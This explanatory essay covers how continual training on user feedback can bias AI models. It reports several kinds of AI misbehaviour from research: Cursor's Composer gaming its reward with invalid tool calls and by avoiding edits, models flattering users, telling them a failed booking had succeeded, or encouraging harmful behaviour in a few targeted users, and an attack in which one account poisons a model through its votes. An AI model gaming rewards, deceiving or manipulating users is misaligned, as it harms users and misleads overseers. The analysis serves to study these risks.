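People's preference for flattery is weaker and less consistent than the GPT-4o case suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses endorsed the user's claims, in three datasets of human choices between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which was produced by paid annotators in five countries. The two responses were most often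 equally agreeable.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so the cases where the user is wrong matter more. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a live product, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. The bias therefore depends heavily on who gives the feedback and in what role, and an average over all topics can hide it.

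Checking whether raters agree does not reveal a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about annotators who work under the same conditions, which may influence all their judgements in the same direction.

Training can amplify a modest preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a model that maximises a learned reward with a KL anchor. Under weak optimisation, the model agrees with false beliefs more often whenever agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the most highly rewarded responses dominate, so a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting responses receive higher rewards on average. The initial change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original rate of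 agreement, so a model that nearly always corrects a certain mistake hardly shifts at first.

However, much sycophancy exists before any training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the rest.

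This is good evidence that human feedback doesn't cause all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about continual updating, because these models had preference training only once, on fixed data. Continual updating on live feedback keeps pushing the model in the same direction. If the developer also resets the anchor to the newest checkpoint after every round, the shift of δ/β can recur each time, and a few points per round would soon add up.

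### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has published the clearest measurements of what happens as a developer gives user feedback more weight. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which responses would receive a Love reaction, and used its score as a reward.

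Only about 0.1% of messages carry a Love reaction, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight on Love reactions of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version handled at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
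|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". In some cases it said goodbye on every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained for Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes increased because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training therefore rewarded goodbyes even though they hadn't made those conversations pleasant.

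In absolute terms, the 28% increase in hearts, on a base of 0.1%, is about 0.3 extra hearts per thousand messages, while messages containing "bye" rose by 21 per thousand.

The loss of safety also has a plausible cause: users rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the Love score penalised valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety violations had already risen at a weight of 0.1 and did not rise further at 0.3, while the helpfulness loss grew from 5% to 16%.

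Changing the weights tests the effect of bias more directly than changing the step size would, because it changes b itself. The effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller. If both versions had reached their anchored optimum, tripling the weight would have cubed the factor by which the odds of "bye" rose, and "bye" would have appeared in about 14% of responses instead of 2.8%. Either training stopped well short of the optimum or the other rewards limited the behaviour.

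Han and colleagues also found that their score predicts users' reactions well. Over ten model versions, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live Love rate. They suggest using the score, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety, to block releases that users would like less. But those ten versions were not trained to increase Love reactions, so the correlation does not show that the score stays reliable once a model has learned to exploit it. It also does not show that Love reactions are the right goal.

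The team had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the product a week or two later. This correlation across users may not hold across versions of a model. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a marketplace that tested about five versions of a push notification and rewarded a same-day response. Users who responded tended to buy more, but across messages the correlation between responses and purchases was about −0.8, so the reward favoured the messages that sold least. Five messages are too few for a firm conclusion, but the correlation became positive when the marketplace measured responses over a longer period.

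Meta's later work gives users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators' preferences provided the main reward, because user signals remained noisy despite heavy filtering. The team tested five of these signals, including Love reactions, and kept two for selecting training examples: a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. The team calls the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

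### Cursor Composer

Cursor's Composer model is the best-documented case of bias in a fast training loop. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs a set of tests and deploys the new checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse.

Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. They do not state whether the reward uses the same measures. If it does, the gains show that training improves what the feedback rewards, but not whether the feedback rewards the right things.

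Composer learned to exploit two faults in its reward. The model calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

With policy gradient training, this can happen even though the model learns nothing directly from discarded examples. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail, and each failure makes that attempt less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so every other action becomes more likely, including the broken call, which is never penalized in training. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

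The second, subtler fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it did not write. The model therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

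The Composer reward evidently lacked a working equivalent, for questions, of the break-even point in Tab's example reward.

In both cases the bias came from how Cursor converted users' behaviour into a reward, whereas users' own preferences were part of the problem with the GPT-4o update and the Love reactions. Once developers find and correct a fault in the conversion, the resting point moves back, but correcting the code doesn't remove a preference among users.

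### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a greater risk in a live loop, because the model can exploit every part of the production system. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, and their objections serve as bug reports for each attempted hack.

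Their argument depends, as they state, on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition fails in the cases discussed here, so it matters whether people notice the failure.

The Composer faults were easy to notice. A programmer who asks for an edit and receives a question knows at once that the edit is missing. Even so, Cursor discovered the fall in editing by monitoring a quantity that the reward did not protect. The reward did not reveal the problem, because asking questions kept it high.

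GPT-4o fits the claim in one respect, because users complained loudly enough for OpenAI to act within two days, after its own tests had failed to stop the release. But they complained in public, while the votes and return visits that OpenAI had measured favoured the update. OpenAI had left GG, the milder version, in use for about a month, and then brought it back. A live loop might make such a change in small steps, with no single release bad enough to cause an outcry.

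A hack that affects few people is even harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

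In another setting, a booking tool failed and the simulated user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure drew negative votes. The researchers wrote gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable simulated users, which made these users easier to identify than real people would be. But the mechanism requires only that some users reward harmful behaviour and that the model can pick up some clue to who they are.

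Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing when the person giving the feedback suffers from the fault and recognises it before the reward is recorded. Programmers who want working code often meet these conditions, but not when the code works and is insecure. An insecure edit that stays in the codebase would count as a success by Cursor's published measure.

### One user's votes

A single user can also bias a model on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on answers but cannot edit answers or training data. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false or harmful answer, then upvotes that answer. Training on those votes changes the answers other users receive.

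The team trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, of which 200 came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about invented creatures, the model picked the attacker's false claim 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. When the model wrote code, 60% of its solutions contained the attacker's insecure pattern. General test scores hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

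Adding feedback from honest users did little to weaken the effect. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious votes all push in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract them. The effect again depends on the ratio b/μ. More ordinary feedback shrinks the attacker's share of each batch, which reduces b, but it also shrinks the share about the attacker's subject, which reduces μ. The result therefore depends on the number of malicious votes relative to honest ones on the same subject.

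The attack was much weaker in other conditions. When the questions about creatures and news were open-ended, the model usually went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Most of the experiments used KTO. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although they describe the two methods' effects as comparable.

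Commercial developers may filter votes or limit how many they use from one account, and the experiments could not test such defences. The experiments also measured the model after a single round of training. If a deployed model were continually updated, honest feedback on the same subject would gradually undo the change once the attacker stopped, at a rate proportional to ημ. This could take a very long time for a subject that other users seldom raise.

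## When the model shapes its own feedback

A released model changes the feedback it will later learn from. The discussion so far has left this out, with a target that was fixed, drifted for outside reasons, or was offset by a constant bias. For example, programmers who dislike long suggestions may switch them off, so only people who like them keep giving feedback. Other users learn what the model does well and ask for more of it, and some come to prefer whatever they are used to.

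Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the result, the data seem to confirm its judgement.

### Convergence and runaway

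Suppose, as an illustration, that a code model's suggestions are θ lines long, and that the length users prefer depends partly on what they have been getting:

preferred length = 10 + kθ

Here k measures how strongly users react to the model. An equilibrium point is a model that is the best response to the feedback it produces, so further training doesn't change it. In this example it satisfies θ = 10 + kθ, which gives θ = 10/(1 − k).

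Suppose the developer collects feedback on one version, trains the next until it matches that feedback exactly, releases it and starts again. The outcome depends on k:

| k | First length | Lengths in later rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | settles at 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20, 30, 40, … | grows by 10 each round |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22, 36.4, 53.7, … | grows faster and faster |
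| −1.5 | 5 | 2.5, 6.25, 0.6, 9.1, … | swings ever more widely around 4 |

At k = 1, users always want ten lines more than they get. When k is above 1, the formula gives a negative length, so there is no equilibrium the model could reach. Cutler and colleagues use a similar example to show that an equilibrium may not exist once the reaction is as strong as the pull towards the target.

Small update steps prevent the swings in the last row but not the runaway growth. Under gradient updates, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a fraction ημ(1 − k) per update. With k = −1.5, the length settles at 4 lines if ημ is below 0.8. With k = 1.2, the fraction is negative, so each update increases the distance. At ημ = 0.01 and 12 updates a day, suggestions would grow from 10 lines to 70 in about a month. Real users would presumably stop adapting well before that, but a linear formula cannot predict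 at what length.

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues measure the reaction by how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model. They prove that full retraining converges to a single equilibrium if this sensitivity is less than the curvature of the loss divided by how strongly the gradient responds to a change in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee requires the loss to be strongly curved everywhere, which a neural network's loss is not.

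Retraining converges more easily when some of the data is not influenced by the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if such data make up a share α of the total, retraining can converge with a reaction 1/(1 − α) times as strong as it otherwise could. In the example, if a developer took half the feedback from paid raters who never use the product, k could approach 2 and retraining would still converge.

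A penalty can also restore convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which increases their watch time. With a penalty of strength c on large predictions, the same arithmetic gives

next θ = (10 + kθ)/(1 + c)

which converges if k lies between −(1 + c) and 1 + c. With k = 1.2 and c = 0.5, the length settles at 33 lines. This is a stable value, but more than three times what users would want without the model's influence.

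Hardt's conclusion is more optimistic. If part of the outcome, such as a video's quality, does not depend on the model, then retraining with a large enough penalty converges on the direction of that part, even if the model's influence is much stronger. This holds when users react equally strongly to every feature. If the strength of the reaction, k, varies, the equilibrium exaggerates the features users adapt to most easily. For example, if two features have the same independent preference of 10 and there is no penalty, the model settles at 10 for a feature with k = 0 and at 50 for one with k = 0.8.

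Hardt also shows how to measure k from three successive versions. In the row for k = 1.2, the length rises by 14.4 and then by 17.3, a ratio of 1.2. The method works only if retraining is noise-free and users' independent preferences stay the same between rounds.

### Tracking an equilibrium

Cutler and colleagues extend their tracking bound to targets that react to the model and also drift for outside reasons. Let γ be the most that the average gradient can change per unit of change in the released model, which in the example is μ times the size of k. If γ is less than μ, the long-run squared distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant multiple of

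ησ²/(μ − γ) + (Δ̄/(η(μ − γ)))²

where Δ̄ is how far the equilibrium itself moves per update. This is the earlier bound with a weaker restoring rate. The proof works because feedback on the current model gives a gradient with a bias of at most γ times the distance from the equilibrium. Such a bias does no lasting harm, for the reason given in the previous section.

Even when the loop is stable, the reaction makes the model track its target less accurately. At k = 0.5, it halves the restoring rate and doubles the equilibrium's movement, because each change in users' independent preferences moves the equilibrium 1/(1 − k) times as far. With the best step size, the squared error rises by a factor of 1/(1 − k)². In the earlier steady-drift illustration, it would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 at k = 0.5, and to about 120 at k = 0.9.

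### An equilibrium need not be the best model

The best achievable point is the model with the lowest loss after users have reacted to it. It generally differs from the equilibrium, but in the example with k = 0.5 the two are the same, because users who get 20 lines want 20 lines.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the model predicts 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five points the prediction rises. At equilibrium, the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But the average squared error is lowest when the model predicts 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The higher prediction is less accurate as a probability, but it makes the coin more predictable. So the model with the lowest error may be one that pushes people into predictable behaviour.

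*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can also converge to an equilibrium that is the worst point. Suppose the loss is ½θ² − θz, where z is a user feature that averages kθ in response to model θ. Each round of retraining sets θ to the current average of z, so with k = 0.8, θ shrinks to zero. But once users have reacted, the average loss is (½ − k)θ², or −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.

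Perdomo and colleagues prove that equilibria lie close to the best models when the loss is strongly convex and the data react weakly to the model. When the data react more strongly, retraining may settle on a model far from the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a problem that has a best model but no equilibrium.

### How a policy can corrupt its reward model

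Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In iterative RLHF, the developer repeats this with comparisons of the policy's latest responses. Those responses become training data for the reward model, so the policy influences its own future reward even if people's preferences never change.

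Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate how a change in the policy affects its score after the reward model has retrained. The gradient has two parts:

total gradient = (direct effect on the score, with the reward model held fixed) + (effect on the score through the change in the reward model)

The direct effect is the standard policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the other part the parameter-steering term, and ordinary RLHF leaves it out.

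They argue that leaving it out can cause alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then retrains on a narrow set of those responses, which can reinforce its errors. They also describe a less direct route, in which the reward model corrects its ratings of those responses, but by then the policy has moved to other responses on which the reward model has little data.

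Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts a simplified version of the missing term back. When the reward model trains on squared error, the correction added to each response's reward is

−(predicted reward − true value) × (sensitivity of the prediction to the reward model's parameters)²

One correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. A response's true value is unknown in practice, so a "lookahead" version estimates the error by comparing two successive reward models. If a response's score has just fallen, the earlier score was probably too high, and the method lowers it further.

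Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO in two artificial settings where they knew the true value. In the simpler one, an action consisted of 50 numbers, only three of which affected its true value, and the reward model was linear. Over 300 rounds of standard training, the policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise its score while the true value fell. With FPO, the policy came close to the best action. In the other setting, the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the best action then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it.

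However, the collapse depended on the reward model's limitations. Standard training largely avoided it when the reward model had two layers of 256 units. Standard training also came close to the best action when the small network was trained on every past sample instead of only the latest 50, though keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help.

The team then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, using one prompt per round. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for the human judge, and the team updated only the last layer of the reward model. Another language model compared the answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, FPO with access to the judge's true preferences beat standard training 63.2% of the time, with 440 wins to 256. The lookahead version won 54.6% of its comparisons that weren't ties, with 242 wins, 201 losses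 and 374 ties.

The 63.2% overstates what foresight alone achieves, because that version queried the judge about all eight candidate responses in each round and standard training did not. The lookahead result is the fairer comparison, but weak. Its p-value of 0.029 is one-sided and reflects variation between questions, not between training runs. The reported comparisons also include only trained models, so they do not show that standard training made Llama worse than it was at the start.

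The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit and nearly reaches it between policy updates. In the neural-network setting, the curvature condition behind this assumption failed at all 81 points checked. The simplified correction still pointed in almost the same direction as the full formula's correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

### What repeated rounds improve

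In other experiments, repeated rounds of RLHF improved the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality.

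In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. When the policy was reset each round, true quality stayed positive at the same distance by the fourth round, and the reward model's score was closer to it. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method tested still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did much better than those trained on the latest round or on a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little at first, but combining their scores worked much better when each model had 160 million parameters.

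The policy's starting point also mattered. The most reliable method was to start each round from the original model and train it against the improved reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover from early over-optimisation, and their average true quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

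This is a concern for continually updated products, which are normally trained from the latest checkpoint. But Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 policy updates in each round, with only a weak anchor. A loop that collects new feedback after every small step gives the policy less time to exploit a stale reward model.

### A bias that comes with quality

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that repeated rounds of feedback can work poorly even when the judges have no wrong preference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that kept mentioning AI or poor answers that did not. Judges preferred the good answers for their quality, but the comparisons did not record why, so the reward model learned to favour mentions of AI as well.

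In 41% of the training pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI" and the rejected one did not; the reverse was true of only 0.12%. Standard RLHF then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. The judge, GPT-4.1, did not favour the keyword itself, since it chose the answer without it 79% of the time when two answers had similar content. In a survey with human judges, the imbalance in the pairs was nearly as large, at 36% to 1.3%.

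Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of iterative RLHF, keeping all earlier comparisons and restarting from the initial model each round. The keyword spread as quickly in rounds two and three as in round one, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five. But the model's win rate against its initial version also rose more slowly in round five.

The bias fell because the best model from each of the early rounds used the keyword in nearly every answer. Most new pairs the loop collected therefore contained it on both sides and provided no signal in its favour. The original pairs remained in the data, but their share shrank. If the later rounds added no pairs that favoured the keyword, the share of such pairs would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by round five. That may still be enough to spread a bias. In a separate test, mixing just 5% of such pairs into ordinary data clearly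 increased the bias when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

The mechanism requires only a correlation between a bias and answer quality, not intent, as the word "tampering" suggests. When the team removed that correlation by making both kinds of answer equally good, the increase disappeared. They had built the correlation deliberately, and they say it is an open question whether one arises in ordinary training.

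### Where the experiments agree and conflict

All three teams find that retraining the reward model does not by itself remove the policy's errors, but they disagree about whether it helps or hurts. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, retraining helped even when the reward model saw only the latest comparisons, while in Gauthier and colleagues' neural-network setting, retraining with a short memory led to collapse. A likely reason for the difference is that Wolf and colleagues reset the policy each round in that comparison, while Gauthier and colleagues let theirs continue for thousands of rounds. Both teams found that larger reward models and a complete record of past data help.

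Hahm and colleagues kept all the data and reset the policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, but still had to give up some quality to reduce the bias. More data of the same kind makes a reward model more accurate on average, but the model still cannot distinguish two properties that nearly always occur together. To separate their effects, the developer needs comparisons that include answers with only one of the properties, such as good answers without the keyword.

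### When the model changes what users want

The judges' preferences stayed fixed in these experiments, but real users' preferences may change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences should count when an AI system can change them.

In one thought experiment, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

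Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and give the example of a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy thought patterns because the user endorsed them at the start.

Other cases are less clear. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. He would want the encouragement now and later wish he had not received it, and neither preference is obviously the product of manipulation.

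Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal choice in many situations. They also note that the same mathematical structure can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation it represents, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right answer. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

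Foresight has opposite effects here and in Gauthier and colleagues' work. They retrain their reward model towards a fixed true value, so a policy that anticipates the retraining has less to gain from overrated responses. Bob's ratings have no fixed standard to return to, so a system that anticipates how they will change benefits from changing them.

A loop that rewards each suggestion separately, within seconds, gives the model little incentive to plan such a change. A system that looked only one step ahead would not accept Bob's initial −100. Carroll and colleagues consider short horizons only a partial remedy, because short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. Preferences can also shift without any planning. In the example with k = 0.5, each version matches what users want at the time, yet over several rounds both the suggested length and the preferred length grow from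 10 lines to 20.

The error at 20 lines is zero when measured against users' current preferences. Without the model's influence, users would have preferred 10 lines, and by that standard the extra ten lines are feedback bias. Developers cannot use the loop's own feedback to decide which description is right, because it records only current preferences. To measure the shift, they would need feedback from people the model has not yet influenced, such as new users.

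## When behaviour changes suddenly instead of fluctuating

Most of the formulas so far assume that the loss is a single bowl, so the average update always pulls the model back towards the same target. But a neural network's loss has many low regions separated by higher ground. Each low region has a basin, the set of points from which the average update leads down into it. If noise carries a model out of its basin, the model moves towards a different low region and may behave differently from then on.

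### How long a model stays in its basin

Near the bottom of a basin, the model's errors follow a bell curve with variance ησ²/2μ, the noise floor. The probability of finding the parameter at distance x is then proportional to exp(−μx²/(ησ²)). Since the loss at that distance is h = ½μx² above the minimum, this is the same as

exp(−2h/(ησ²))

Each further rise of the same height multiplies the probability of the model climbing that high by the same small factor, because the noise has to outweigh the pull toward the bottom of the basin for longer. To leave the basin, the model must climb at least as high as the lowest point on its rim. If that point is h above the bottom, the expected escape time grows roughly as exp(2h/(ησ²)).

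Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, prove a general version for losses with many basins. They show that the time a model takes to reach the lowest minimum depends on the hardest trap it may fall into, even if that trap is off the direct route. They tested the formula on a function with three minima, using 500 simulated runs at each step size η. The logarithm of the time rose almost linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope.

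Their result gives only the exponent. A classical formula from chemical physics, due to Kramers, multiplies the exponential by about 2π/(ημ) if the rim is as sharply curved as the bottom. For illustration, let μ = 1, σ² = 1 and h = 0.03, with 12 updates a day:

| Step size | Noise floor (variance) | Expected time in the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 17 months |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 58 years |
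| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 47,000 years |

Halving the step size from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the variance but makes the expected stay about 800 times as long. Doubling the feedback per update has nearly the same effect, because the exponent depends on the product ησ².

A small step therefore keeps a good model in place but also traps a model that starts in a poor basin. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some losses, any fixed step small enough to settle near the best point takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the steps start large and shrink gradually, the time grows only polynomially, because the large steps let the model cross barriers freely and each stage gives the next a good starting point. The theorem covers losses that split into small independent groups of parameters,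 and there is no reason to think a language model's loss does.

By the same mechanism, a developer who temporarily raises a deployed model's step size to catch up with a sudden change in users' needs may also push the model out of a good basin.

### Which basin the model prefers

Over a very long run, the model visits every basin but spends more time in some than in others. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) proves that the share of time near each low point is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where η is the learning rate and the energy E depends on the loss and the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, E is 2/σ² times the loss.

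If two otherwise identical basins differ in loss by 0.01 and σ² = 1, the model spends about 2% of its time in the worse basin at a step size of 0.005, 12% at 0.01, and 27% at 0.02.

The loss here measures what users' feedback rewards, so the preferred basin may be one the developer does not want. The step size also affects the model's long-run average position by changing how much time it spends in each basin. The earlier result that a smaller step leaves feedback bias unchanged therefore holds only within one basin. In practice, a model with a small step may be replaced before it reaches its long-run distribution.

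If the noise varies from place to place, the model may tend to settle in a basin that does not have the lowest loss. The theorem also requires some noise everywhere, which a live loop may not provide. Under Cursor's example reward, a model that had stopped making suggestions would always earn zero. Without an anchor, its updates would have no pull and no noise, so it would never start making suggestions again.

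### Rare, very large updates

The exponential formula also assumes that very large errors in the gradient are extremely rare. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) studies heavy-tailed noise, where the probability of an error larger than z falls only as a power of z, roughly 1/z^α. Under such noise, the model usually leaves its basin in a single large jump, after a time roughly proportional to 1/η^α.

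Many developers use gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. If the model then needs J large jumps to get out, the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/η^(J(α−1)+1). With α = 1.5, halving the step size η makes this time 2.8 times as long if one jump is enough and 5.7 times as long if it takes three. Both factors are far smaller than the 800 in the earlier example.

Averaging feedback over thousands of users makes the combined error look Gaussian if their mistakes are independent, but not if one cause affects them all. For example, a logging fault that recorded rejections as acceptances for an afternoon could cause a jump in the model's parameters. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that clipping prevents a single jump from carrying a model out of a wide basin.

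### The safety basin

Experiments on open models show that safety can change abruptly as the parameters move. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the parameters of four chat models in random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. Refusals stayed near their original level within a region the paper calls the safety basin, then collapsed almost like a step function outside it, though the models still wrote fluently. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions declined gradually.

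A safety basin is a different kind of basin from those in the escape formula. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same flat region and steep edge when they scored answers as pass or fail, but a smooth landscape when they measured the answers' probabilities. The edge of a safety basin may therefore not be a barrier in the loss.

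A smooth change can look like a step when a test always takes the model's more probable response, as Peng and colleagues' tests did. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request fall steadily from 4 to −4 as the parameters move. A model that samples its answers at random refuses 98% of the time at the start, 50% halfway and 2% at the end. If the more probable response is always taken, the model refuses every time until halfway and never after that. Chen and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the wording of answers often changes inside the basin while the answers remain correct.

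Without a barrier, the exponential protection disappears. Suppose users' reactions do not depend on one direction in parameter space, and safety collapses at a distance of about 0.24 either way, which is where the loss in the parabola above has risen by 0.03. The parameter then follows a random walk because nothing pulls it back. At η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, it reaches an edge after an average of 600 updates, or 50 days, compared with 58 years with the barrier. Halving the step size extends this only to 200 days.

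The effect of changing a model's weights depends on the direction of the change as much as its size. Chen and colleagues estimate, with 99% confidence, that small random changes leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact in over 90% of directions. In some other directions, a tiny change destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moved the model in a direction where the safe region was narrower than in random directions. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the model's refusals but left its other abilities intact.

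### Losing safety through harmless training

Fraser et al. and Alssum et al. found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. More recently, Guo, Chen et al. (2026) showed how quickly this can happen in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned all the parameters of two open models on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training on about 10,000 examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each model complied.

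| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety training | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety training | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

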